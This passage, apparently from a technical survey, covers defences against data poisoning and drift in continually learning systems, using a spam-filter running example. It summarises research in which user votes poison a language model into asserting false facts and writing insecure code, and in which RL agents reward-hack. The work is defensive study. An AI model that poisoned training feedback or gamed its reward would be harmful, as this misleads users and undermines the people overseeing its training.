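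The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the filter. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial problems in which only a size limit protects the learner and one poisoned example arrives for every ten clean ones. In the first, the sign of a single feature gives the answer, so each clean example repairs the whole model and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one of them, so repairs are slow and the attacker can, with probability above 0.99, cause errors on at least half of the first 1,000,000 clean examples. A spam filter with a large vocabulary is closer to the second problem, since most words appear in few messages.

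A loss of 20–30% would also hurt a system that learns from only seven honest corrections per interval, leaving it with five or six. A filter based on distance removes the examples that differ most from earlier ones, so the loss isn't random.

All the results for the centroid and Slab filters depend on clean data. Wang and colleagues computed the centroids from a separate set that the attacker could not tamper with. A live system can do the same by building the filter from a trusted set of examples that people have collected and checked outside the stream. If it instead recomputes the centroids from recently accepted data, poisoned examples just inside the threshold can move the centroids, and the guarantee no longer applies. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) addresses spam collections that are already poisoned. Its method tests whether the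 examples labelled as spam fit a mixture of two groups better than a single group, and it gave promising results on a public mail collection.

### Measuring an example's effect

A data filter can also train a model on an example and see whether the model gets worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) proposed this method, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They worked with SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam.

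The attack that prompted the defence uses correct labels. The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, users correctly report it, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes blocked so much good mail that most users would have gained nothing from the filter. That 1% share understates the attacker's contribution, since some messages contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When such messages made up 2% of the total, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail. A size limit would catch this crude version. If each word is a feature that is 0 or 1, the feature vector of a dictionary message has a length of 314, compared with 30 for a message with 900 different words.

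To test a message, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the initial pool of mail, and repeats the draw five times. For each draw, it trains the filter with and without the tested message and counts the errors on the validation messages. If the message makes the average result significantly worse, RONI excludes it from training. The training sets are small enough that a single message can have a visible effect.

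In a preliminary test, Nelson and colleagues applied RONI to 120 ordinary spam messages and to 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. RONI flagged every attack message and none of the ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified good messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is clear but not large, and the test was small.

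RONI failed completely against a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words likely to appear in it. In one experiment with a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. RONI doesn't detect the harm because its validation messages don't include the future bid. The watch seller could benefit from the same gap if the validation mail contains no watch advertisements.

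The number of training runs RONI needs depends on how many examples it tests. For the 57 corrections in the watch seller's interval, it would need 290 small runs, five without any of the corrections and five with each one. Testing all 3,470 messages in the interval would take 17,355 runs. The method also assumes that the pool it samples from is clean.

### Comparing two forecasts

RONI measures the immediate effect of an example, but some harm develops only over many updates. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) considers longer-term effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns to increase a numerical reward. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which the agent finds behaviour that earns more reward but serves the intended goal less well. No attacker is involved, but the system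 must still decide whether to learn from a new piece of data.

The data in question are transitions. Each records a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. For a new transition, modification-considering value learning works as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps on the stored data, one with the new transition and one without.
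2. It simulates how each copy would behave from the same starting situations.
3. It scores both with the agent's current estimate of future reward, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition for training only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

The frozen estimate adds the rewards that a learned model predicts for the simulated steps to a prediction of the rewards after them. If this estimate is within ε of the true value for both copies, an accepted transition can make the forecast agent at most 2ε worse than the alternative, because the estimate could be ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted transitions.

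Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Unprotected agents exploited the faulty rewards, while protected agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the grid worlds, each check took 10,000 training steps and 1,200 simulated steps. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, even though the method checked only transitions whose reward differed noticeably from the prediction. Harmful data with a reward close to the prediction would enter unchecked.

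The method had to look several updates ahead. A version that compared the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because by the time one step changed the agent's behaviour, the estimate was already biased towards the hack.

The method failed in other ways too:

- Without initial training on data free of reward hacking, it gave no protection.
- It can't reject a hack that the estimate already values. If a boat-racing agent has learned that collecting boosts is good, the method will accept data that teach it to circle and collect boosts forever.
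- Detection became less consistent when the number of supervisors shown in one grid world rose from one to ten, although this changed only the appearance of the scene.
- In a world where a bucket made every tomato look watered, the method worked only with a simulator that knew the true state of the tomatoes.

The experiments also leave some doubt about how much the comparison adds. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and accepted every transition, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The benefit was clearest in one grid world, where the frozen model contained errors and performance collapsed without the comparison.

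An engineer could adapt the idea to a spam filter by training two copies on the next few hours of mail, one with a suspicious group of corrections and one without, and comparing them on a trusted set. The engineer would have to wait for that mail or simulate it. Opryshko and colleagues did not test the method on classifiers or against attackers.

### Poisoning a language model through votes

Companies that run chatbots can collect votes on the answers and use them in later training. A user who can vote on answers but not write them can still influence what the model says. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed this on two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The simulated attacker uses a prompt that leads the model to produce either a true statement or a chosen false one, more or less at random, and votes for the false one. Training on the votes then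 makes the false statement more likely, including in answers to ordinary questions.

The main experiments used 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from individual positive and negative votes. After training, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about an invented animal. The share of answers that treated the animal as real rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question. The model scored about the same as before on a general knowledge test, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the change. Here, unlike in the Tay case, user feedback is known to have changed the parameters.

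The attack worked even when honest votes far outnumbered poisoned ones. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning and 73% after training on a set with 100 clean examples for every poisoned one. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They suggest that honest feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so can't cancel the false claim. Likewise, in the problem with 10,000 features, most clean examples do nothing to repair the feature under attack.

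The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% poisoning, the false facts did not appear in open-ended answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, they appeared in 16% of those answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. With 200 poisoned examples, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to overturn what it knows.

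DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also gave smaller effects. Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% for the false claim in multiple choice, relative to the untrained model, and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these results comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the 51–65% above. The experiments used simulated votes and had none of the safeguards a commercial provider might have.

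Other work restricts the attacker to reversing preferences in an existing dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that reduces the number of reversals needed for a given effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a reversed preference affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a false numerical reward does.

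Hillel and colleagues did not test any defence. A reviewer who checks facts could act as a labelling oracle for a sample of the votes, but would have to find a few hundred poisoned votes among many thousands. A RONI-style test would need to include a question about the claim the attacker chose. A provider could also exclude votes on answers whose wording came from the prompt, since this attack depends on them. But translations, summaries and edited drafts also reuse the user's wording, so the provider would lose honest feedback on some of the most common tasks.

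## Telling an attack from a real change

A data filter that rejects unusual examples also rejects the first examples of a real change. The Slab filter, for instance, treats a false report and an honest early report of a new kind of mail the same way if both differ from past data by the same amount. If engineers remove the filter, the model will follow real changes, but it will also follow changes an attacker introduces.

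### Two streams with the same data

Suppose 50 accounts mark a watch advertisement as "not spam" within five minutes. The accounts might belong to 50 customers of a new, genuine watch shop who found its newsletter in their junk folders. They might instead all belong to a seller of fake watches who copied that newsletter. The spam filter should learn from the reports in the first case and ignore them in the second, but it receives the same features and labels in both.

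No rule that uses only these data can reliably accept the reports when the shop is genuine and reject them when they are false. If a rule accepts the reports with probability a, it is wrong with probability 1 − a when the shop is genuine and with probability a when the reports are false. These two probabilities add up to 1, so a stricter rule accepts fewer false reports only by rejecting more genuine ones. In Bayesian terms, the data are equally likely under both explanations, so they don't change the odds of an attack.

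*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies the general case, in which a fraction α of the examples is genuine and the rest can be anything. If α is at most one half, the bad examples can form a second, equally plausible dataset, so the learner may have to return a list of possible answers instead of one. In the watch seller's batch, 7 of 57 corrections are genuine, so α is about 12%.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) proves that anyone who effectively poisons a dataset also makes the attack detectable. Intuitively, poisoned data must depend statistically on the clean data to work. But the proof covers a dataset, and the clean data in a live stream may themselves have changed.

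### Information from outside the stream

A small trusted set can show which answer on the list is right. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes an algorithm that produces a short list of hypotheses from the untrusted data, after which the trusted examples are used to select one. This can take far fewer trusted examples than the model has parameters. For the spam filter, engineers could train one candidate with the 50 reports and one without, then have reviewers check messages on which the two disagree. If the better candidate is right on 90% of those messages, a majority of five random checks will pick it about 99% of the time. The checked messages have to be recent, because a trusted set from last month contains nothing from the new shop and would favour the old model.

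The provider also knows how old each account is. If 2% of the people who normally report mail have accounts less than a week old, about one of 50 genuine customers would have an account that new. Finding 45 would point strongly to an attack. This evidence is weaker if the attacker opened the accounts months ago, or if the service has just opened in Portugal and many honest users are new.

Agreement between independent sources also helps distinguish an attack from a real change. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that if an adversary can alter each example in a single pool with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). With α = 10%, that limit is 11%. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that the limit disappears if the data come from separate sources and the adversary controls fewer than half of them. With enough data from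 each source, the learner can then get as close as desired to the best available model. Fifty accounts with one owner count as a single source, so the provider has to group accounts by device, payment method or employer before counting how many sources agree. It can also compare user reports with mail sent to addresses it created only to attract spam.

### Drift detectors under attack

An attacker can fake a change or hide a real one from a drift detector. Suppose he controls 1% of the labelled examples the detector sees, and the filter's true error rate is about to rise from 2% to 3%. Before the rise, he makes sure the filter gets all his examples wrong, so the visible error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 1% = 2.98%. After the rise, he lets it get only 1% of them wrong, so the visible rate is still 0.99 × 3% + 0.01% = 2.98%. No detector can find the change from this error rate alone. The attacker must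 be active before the change and know when it occurs.

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, prove a limit on locating changes in the average of a noisy quantity. If an attacker controls a share ε of the data at each moment and the clean data have standard deviation σ, no method can reliably locate a shift smaller than about σ√ε, however long the record is. An attacker who controls four times as much of the data can therefore hide a shift twice as large. Li and Yu also created a fake change in a record of daily air pollution in Beijing by altering some of the values. An existing robust method found two changes in the original record but only the fake one in the altered record. Their own method found the same two changes in both.

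*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of attack on a learner that adapts to drift. In an instance-based attack, individual examples have false labels or altered features. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern. This makes them harder to filter out, because they are consistent with one another, as genuine examples of a real change would be.

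The RRBM-DD detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. It measures the reconstruction error on batches of 25 to 100 examples and signals drift when the earlier trend in that error no longer helps to predict the new one. Two additions protect the network's training from poisoned data. The first reduces the influence of examples with extreme losses, and the second switches off inputs that look like noise. The first helped more against instance-based attacks, and the second helped more against concept-based ones.

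Korycki and Krawczyk compared the drift detector RRBM-DD with five older detectors on six artificial and six real streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples. Each detector decided when a decision tree should adapt. To simulate attacks, they either gave 5–25% of the examples a false label or inserted 10–100 fake concepts of 250 examples each. With the older detectors, the tree's accuracy approached random guessing on many streams as the share of false labels rose, and fell below it under the heaviest attacks with fake concepts. With RRBM-DD, accuracy did not decline sharply even at 25% false labels.

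The comparison has weaknesses. Korycki and Krawczyk judged the detectors by the tree's accuracy and did not count false or missed alarms. The formula for their summary score measures the share of accuracy lost, so lower scores should be better, but they treat the highest as best. They also used synthetic attacks, none designed to defeat RRBM-DD.

RRBM-DD can't distinguish an attack from a real change if the data are identical. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poisoned examples will usually be a small part of the stream, perhaps arriving periodically, while a real change becomes more and more common. A patient spammer can violate this assumption, and a genuine two-hour fraud campaign fits their description of an attack better than their description of a real change.

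Recent experiments also suggest caution in treating an alarm as a sign of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on data from networks of connected devices, using EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors. When the attack reversed labels, the alarms did not clearly overlap with the poisoned examples. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked malware classifiers together with their drift detectors and found that more poison sometimes made the attack less successful.

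### Guarantees based on time

An attacker can easily create more false reports, but he can't send them last month. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore place no limit on the number of poisoned examples and limit the attacker's time instead. They use two measures:

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

t_first and t_last are the arrival times of the first and last poisoned examples, and t_end is the end of data collection, all measured in whole periods. In a ten-day record, an attack on days 3 to 5 has an earliness of eight days and a duration of three.

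The guarantees hold only if the attacker can't set the timestamps directly. A spammer can write any date in a message's header, so a mail provider would have to use the time its own server received the message or report.

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in every period on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote on each answer. Suppose the spam filter trains one model a day on that day's data and uses the votes of the latest seven. An attack that began within the last three days can affect at most three of them. If all seven classify a message as spam, the attacker can't change the result, however many false reports they submit. A divided vote usually gives less protection.

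Longer training windows weaken the guarantee against attacks of limited duration. If each model trains on n periods of data, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect τ + n − 1 models. For example, when each model trains on three days of data, a single day of poisoning affects three models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. They updated the models monthly and tested them on the last 35 months. A single model trained on the latest month chose the right category 54.09% of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For what they call a sizable share of the headlines, the correct answer was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes, assuming the data were clean, and did not run any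 attacks.

This protection slows learning, because the theorem applies to honest data too. If seven daily models all classify the new shop's newsletter as spam, it would take at least four days of reports, whether genuine or false, to change the result. How much the slower learning matters depends on the subject. In the headline test, training a single model on 12 months of data instead of one month raised accuracy on travel from 52% to 62% but lowered it on world news from 59% to 26%.

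### A model that corrects its own labels

*Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), by Doak, Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduces a method (SUMER) for handling data that drifts "naturally or adversarially". SUMER tries to keep a model current without waiting for people to label the data. The deployed model labels new examples itself, a correction step changes or removes labels that look wrong, and the model trains on the result.

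Doak and colleagues did not test either kind of drift. On an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes and 20 labelled points, self-updating raised accuracy by just over 2% on a stream whose distribution stayed the same. When they reversed 20% of the labels at random, error correction added about 5%. The experiments included no attacker, and random label errors are a poor substitute for one. On satellite images of ships, self-updating improved performance by about 10% when only 5–10% of the images had labels. For the simulated stream of ship images, the researchers left out the pictures they associated with drift, and they state that their research did not address it.

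Doak and colleagues also found a weakness that they call model coupling. Some correction methods estimate how often each class is mislabeled without considering the features of each example, but a model's mistakes depend on those features. The correction step may then produce the same labels as the model and correct nothing. For instance, it could repeat the spam filter's mistake with the clinic's reminders. They suggest building the correction model separately or giving it different features. For the watch advertisement, it would need information that the spam filter lacks, such as the age of the accounts.

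### Holding data back

Some outside information arrives only later, so a system can quarantine new data before training on it. With a 24-hour hold, the spam filter still updates every five minutes, but each update uses reports from the same time the day before. During the hold, reviewers can group similar reports and check a few from each group. The provider can also delete reports from accounts it has closed for abuse. If the watch seller continued all day, he would file 14,400 false reports alongside about 2,000 honest ones, and even a small random sample would reveal him. But if nobody checks the data, the hold only delays the attack by a day.

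The hold also leaves the model a day behind new spam. In the two-hour fraud campaign described earlier, 3,750 of the 10,000 messages got through with five-minute updates, but all 10,000 would get through with the hold. If a campaign instead sent 10,000 messages a day for five days, the hold would raise the number that get through from about 310 to about 10,300. The filter also unlearns patterns a day late, so it would keep sending order confirmations to the junk folder for an extra day after a big sale.

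Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose the hold lets through an extra 3,000 spam messages a day, while a successful poisoning attack would let through 60,000 before engineers repaired the filter. If reviewers catch every attack, the hold reduces total spam when attacks occur more than once every 20 days. If they catch half, the threshold is once every ten days. The provider can reduce the extra spam by releasing reports for training as soon as a reviewer confirms them.

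### Limiting each source's share

A system can also limit how much any one source contributes to an update. A limit of one report per account would not stop the watch seller, who has 50 accounts. Suppose instead that accounts less than 30 days old together receive at most a tenth of the weight in each batch, and that the seven honest corrections come from older accounts. The 50 false reports combined then count for 0.78 of one honest correction. Under the same assumptions as before, the advertisement's spam probability takes about eight and a half hours to fall from 0.90 to 0.5, compared with one hour without the limit.

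Once the probability falls below 0.5, the advertisements reach users' inboxes, and honest users can report them as spam. If one of the seven honest corrections in an interval is such a report, it outweighs all 50 false reports and pushes the probability back up. Without the limit, it would have had little effect.

The limit also reduces the influence of honest new users. When the mail service opens in Portugal, nearly everyone who can correct the filter's mistakes in Portuguese has a new account, and together they get only a tenth of the weight. An attacker who opens his accounts 31 days in advance avoids the limit.

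## Limiting how far one update can move the model

Some bad examples get past data filters and limits on each source's weight. Engineers therefore also limit how far an example can move the parameters, whatever it contains. The usual method is gradient clipping. If a gradient g is longer than a chosen length c, the training step shortens it to c and keeps its direction:

g_clipped = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

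With learning rate η, each example then moves the parameters by at most ηc, and n bad examples move them by at most nηc through their own gradients. If η = 0.01 and c = 1, 500 bad examples can move them 5 units. The four-feature spam filter's parameter list, (−1.0, 0.4, 0.2, −2.0), is only 2.28 units long, so 5 units is enough to negate every weight. The total effect can be larger, because good examples produce different gradients once the parameters have moved.

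Clipping slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop one. Without clipping, the watch seller got his advertisement past the filter after 12 updates. His false reports start with gradients of length 1.56. If the filter clips every gradient to a maximum length of 0.5 before averaging the batch, he needs 29 updates, or nearly two and a half hours. Clipping also weakens honest corrections. The report on the parcel message had a gradient of length 1.04, so clipping would roughly halve its effect.

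If the system clips gradients only after averaging them across the batch, one example with an enormous gradient can still set the direction of the whole update.

### Anchoring the parameters

An anchor is a penalty for moving away from a saved list of parameters θ₀. The training step adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this term is λ(θ − θ₀), so every update also pulls the parameters back by a fraction ηλ of their distance from θ₀:

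θ(t+1) − θ₀ = (1 − ηλ)(θ(t) − θ₀) − ηg(t)

Let d(t) be the distance ‖θ(t) − θ₀‖. If no gradient is longer than c and ηλ is at most 1, then

d(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηλ)d(t) + ηc

If d(t) is at most c/λ, the right-hand side is at most c/λ − ηc + ηc = c/λ. A model that starts at θ₀ has d(0) = 0, so it stays within c/λ of θ₀ however long the stream runs. The limit is c/λ because, at that distance, the anchor's pull toward θ₀ is equal in size to the largest permitted gradient.

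With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 units. In the worst case, 500 bad examples move the model 1.84 units, compared with 5 without the penalty, and 5,000 move it 2 units instead of 50. The system must clip the data's gradient before adding the penalty. If it clips the sum, one very large gradient can outweigh the penalty, and the limit no longer holds.

The limit applies to honest data as well. In the earlier example of hidden drift, the best weight for "parcel" rose by 0.01 at every update. After 200 updates, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, the best weight would be further from the anchor than the filter could ever move. A smaller λ would let the filter move further, but it would also let an attacker move it just as far.

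Engineers can instead move the anchor when a candidate passes a gate, the test required before an update serves users. The candidate's parameters then become the new θ₀. After k moves, the model can be up to (k + 1)c/λ from where it started, so the protection depends on the gate. If the anchor moved automatically every night, an attacker could gain up to 1.53 units a day in this example, with no limit on the total.

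### Small changes with large effects

Limiting how far an update can move a model's parameters doesn't directly limit how much its outputs change. In a linear spam filter, a parameter change Δθ alters a message's score by Δθ · x, where x is the message's feature vector. For a message with 900 different words, whose feature vector has a length of 30, a parameter change of length 0.1 can alter the score by 3. That is enough to raise the message's spam probability from 0.18 to 0.82, although each of the 900 weights changes by only 0.0033. A much larger change to the weight of a word that nobody uses would have no effect. In a neural network, small changes can also compound across layers. If an update makes each of 20 layers strengthen its signal by an extra 5%, the output becomes 2.65 times as large.

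Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) found in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* that the distance a model's parameters moved was a poor guide to damage. They studied small language models that keep updating some parameters during use. Their main model took one clipped gradient step after every 1,024 tokens. When it learned from its own output, it moved 0.0086 from its starting parameters on the researchers' scale and became much worse at predicting human-written text. When it learned from the output of a frozen copy of itself, it moved 0.0139 with little damage. When it learned from human-written text, it moved 0.0176 and improved. A distance limit of 0.01 would have allowed the harmful updates and restricted the useful ones.

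Engineers can limit the change in outputs instead. They run the old and new models on a set of reference messages and penalise the difference between the answers, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_old · ln(p_old/p_new), summed over the possible answers

If the spam probability of a message rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the divergence is 0.0002. If it rises to 0.60, the divergence is 0.081, about 400 times as much. Limiting the divergence prevents sudden changes in how the model treats familiar mail. It also preserves the old model's mistakes on that mail, and it doesn't directly protect messages unlike those in the reference set, such as the competitor's future bid that RONI failed to protect.

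### Replay and parameter averaging

A model that trains only on new examples can lose what it learned from older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Replay prevents this by mixing stored older examples into each batch. A spam filter could replay order confirmations from before a big sale, so that a few days of reports from annoyed users don't make it start marking order confirmations as spam.

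Sophos, a security company, compared several remedies on its own malware detector. Retraining the whole network on old and new samples took about a week, but the company wanted updates to take about an hour. When half the samples in an update were old, the detector did well on old malware but worse on new malware than when 10% or 25% were old. Lower learning rates preserved old patterns but hurt detection of new malware.

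Sophos also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for the old data more heavily than changes to others. This method needs no stored samples, but it did poorly on old malware when used alone. Sophos concluded that replay gave the best combination of detection and cost. However, the company was testing its own product, and it tested for forgetting rather than attacks.

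Replay can slow a model's response to a real change in how inputs relate to labels. If fraudsters copy a courier's notice, replaying the genuine notices in the store keeps training the filter to accept that wording. A poisoned example in the store also enters training repeatedly, so engineers need to check what they keep.

Parameter averaging reduces the effect of noise in single updates. The system trains θ as usual but serves a moving average:

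θ̄(t) = βθ̄(t−1) + (1 − β)θ(t)

With β = 0.999, an unrepresentative batch has little effect on the served model if later batches soon reverse it. The average still absorbs a lasting shift, reaching half of it after 693 updates (2.4 days for the spam filter) and 90% after eight days. Averaging therefore gives engineers time to notice steady poisoning but doesn't prevent it.

### Collapse in test-time adaptation

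Researchers have tested these limits over long runs in test-time adaptation, where a model adapts to unlabelled inputs while in use and so has to learn from its own predictions. A well-known method, Tent, changes some of the parameters to reduce the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p ln p, which makes the model more confident. If a model with two possible answers gives the wrong one a probability of 0.6, Tent pushes that probability towards 1. Entropy is lowest when the model is completely confident, even if it gives every input the same answer.

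*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) showed how such errors accumulate. Image classifiers were tested on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, one kind after another. On a dataset with 100 classes, Tent's error rate rose from 37.2% on the first kind to 90.4% on the last. The unadapted model's error rate on the last kind was 41.2%.

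Their own method, CoTTA, combines three protections. A teacher model, whose parameters are a moving average of the adapting student's, supplies the training labels. For uncertain images, the teacher averages its answers over several randomly altered copies. After each update, CoTTA also restores a random selection of the student's parameters W to their original values W₀:

W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

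Each entry of M is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With p = 0.01, each parameter returns to its original value about once every 100 updates. On average, this pulls the model back almost exactly as an anchor with ηλ = 0.01 would. On a dataset with ten classes, Tent had an error rate of 20.7%. The averaged teacher alone lowered it to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration as well lowered it to 16.2%.

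These streams were too short to show whether CoTTA stays stable. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run contains 7.5 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and the images gradually change from one kind of damage to another. CCC has three levels of difficulty, with nine runs each. Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation.

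Their own method, RDumb, uses an existing adaptation rule called ETA and resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 updates. EATA uses the same rule with an anchor instead of resets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 network, with results on an older test of 750,000 images for comparison.

| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
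| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with an anchor) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA looked safe on the shorter test but collapsed on the longer one. Press and colleagues describe CoTTA as restoring 0.1% of the parameters per update, a tenth of the rate that Wang and colleagues reported, so their version may have had weaker protection. But other teams later saw CoTTA collapse on CCC too. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in Tent or two other methods, but its stream had only 256 batches, compared with about 117,000 in a full CCC run.

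The anchor worked well on this network but failed on a vision transformer, where EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model. A stronger penalty didn't help. This is consistent with the c/λ bound, because a collapsed model can lie within the permitted distance. In a separate experiment without resets, the parameters grew only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm on their size would have come too late.

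RDumb scored 50.2% with the same transformer. Resets work well here because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and then slowly declines. It peaked after about 200 updates, so with a reset every 1,000 updates, the model spends only about a fifth of its time returning to that peak. On a separate set of images, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. With clipped gradients, a reset every T updates also keeps the parameters within Tηc of their original values.

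Even with resets, adaptation can make a model worse. With one of the nine networks tested on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%. A spam filter reset to an old snapshot may need far more than 200 updates to catch up, because honest corrections are scarce.

### Freezing the teacher

CoTTA's teacher is a moving average of the student's weights, so the student's mistakes enter the labels it learns from. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen teacher, which never changes. With only CoTTA's basic loss, the student scored 27.3% with an averaged teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one on the usual sequence of damaged images. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, the student scored 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one. The unadapted model scored 18.0%.

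They then compared averaged and frozen teachers in four complete methods, running 40 long tests of each version. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 tests with averaged teachers and in three with frozen ones. A slower average only postponed the loss of accuracy. With β = 0.9999, CoTTA did better than the frozen version over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100.

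A frozen teacher also restricts useful learning. In one long test where CoTTA had adapted well, freezing its teacher cut accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. The student can surpass the teacher by learning to give consistent answers across altered versions of an image, but the teacher still keeps it close to the original model.

That is harmful if the original model is useless on the new data. On CCC-Hard, the unadapted ResNet-50 is right about 1% of the time, yet many methods keep pulling towards it at full strength. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) weakens the pull when the original model is uncertain, multiplying its strength by 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the original model's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. With resets added, the method had the lowest error in eight of nine tests, but on ResNet-50 its average advantage over the best earlier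 method was only 1.05 percentage points. The pull stays strong when the original model is confidently wrong, as an old spam filter might be about a new kind of fraud.

### Deciding when and what to reset

A fixed schedule can erase useful learning or leave a collapsing model in place for hundreds of updates. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead reset when predictions become concentrated on a few classes. Their method averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities p and computes

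C = Σ p ln p, summed over the classes

C is lowest when the probabilities are equal and rises towards zero as one class dominates. When C exceeds its moving average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers the method resets. After the reset, an anchor pulls important parameters towards their averages from earlier in the run.

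Lim and colleagues applied the adaptive method to ROID, which continually blends the adapting model with the original. On CCC-Hard, ROID scored 12.48% alone, 15.41% with resets every 1,000 updates, and 22.21% with the adaptive method. On CCC-Easy, the three versions scored within two points of one another.

The timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset both seemed to matter. On a subset of the CCC-Hard data, the full method scored 21.36%, compared with 17.16% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 15.99% when every reset covered all layers. However, the fixed schedule reset the model every 20,000 updates, a far longer interval than RDumb's. Lim and colleagues also chose their settings on a small part of CCC-Hard, the level with the largest gains.

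A batch that really contains mostly one class can trigger a false alarm. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is still useful then, because such a batch would bias the next update. In their test, a lower threshold produced more false alarms and better accuracy. A lower threshold may not improve accuracy for a spam filter that takes days to relearn what a reset erases.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy or distribution of its predictions changes sharply. On CCC-Medium, this raised accuracy from 41.61% with scheduled resets to 44.20%. A partial reset, which moves all parameters only part of the way back, gave 41.67%, so complete resets did better here. But the evidence is weak, because the paper gives the overall gain as 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another, and a separate table lists 44.3% for partial resets.

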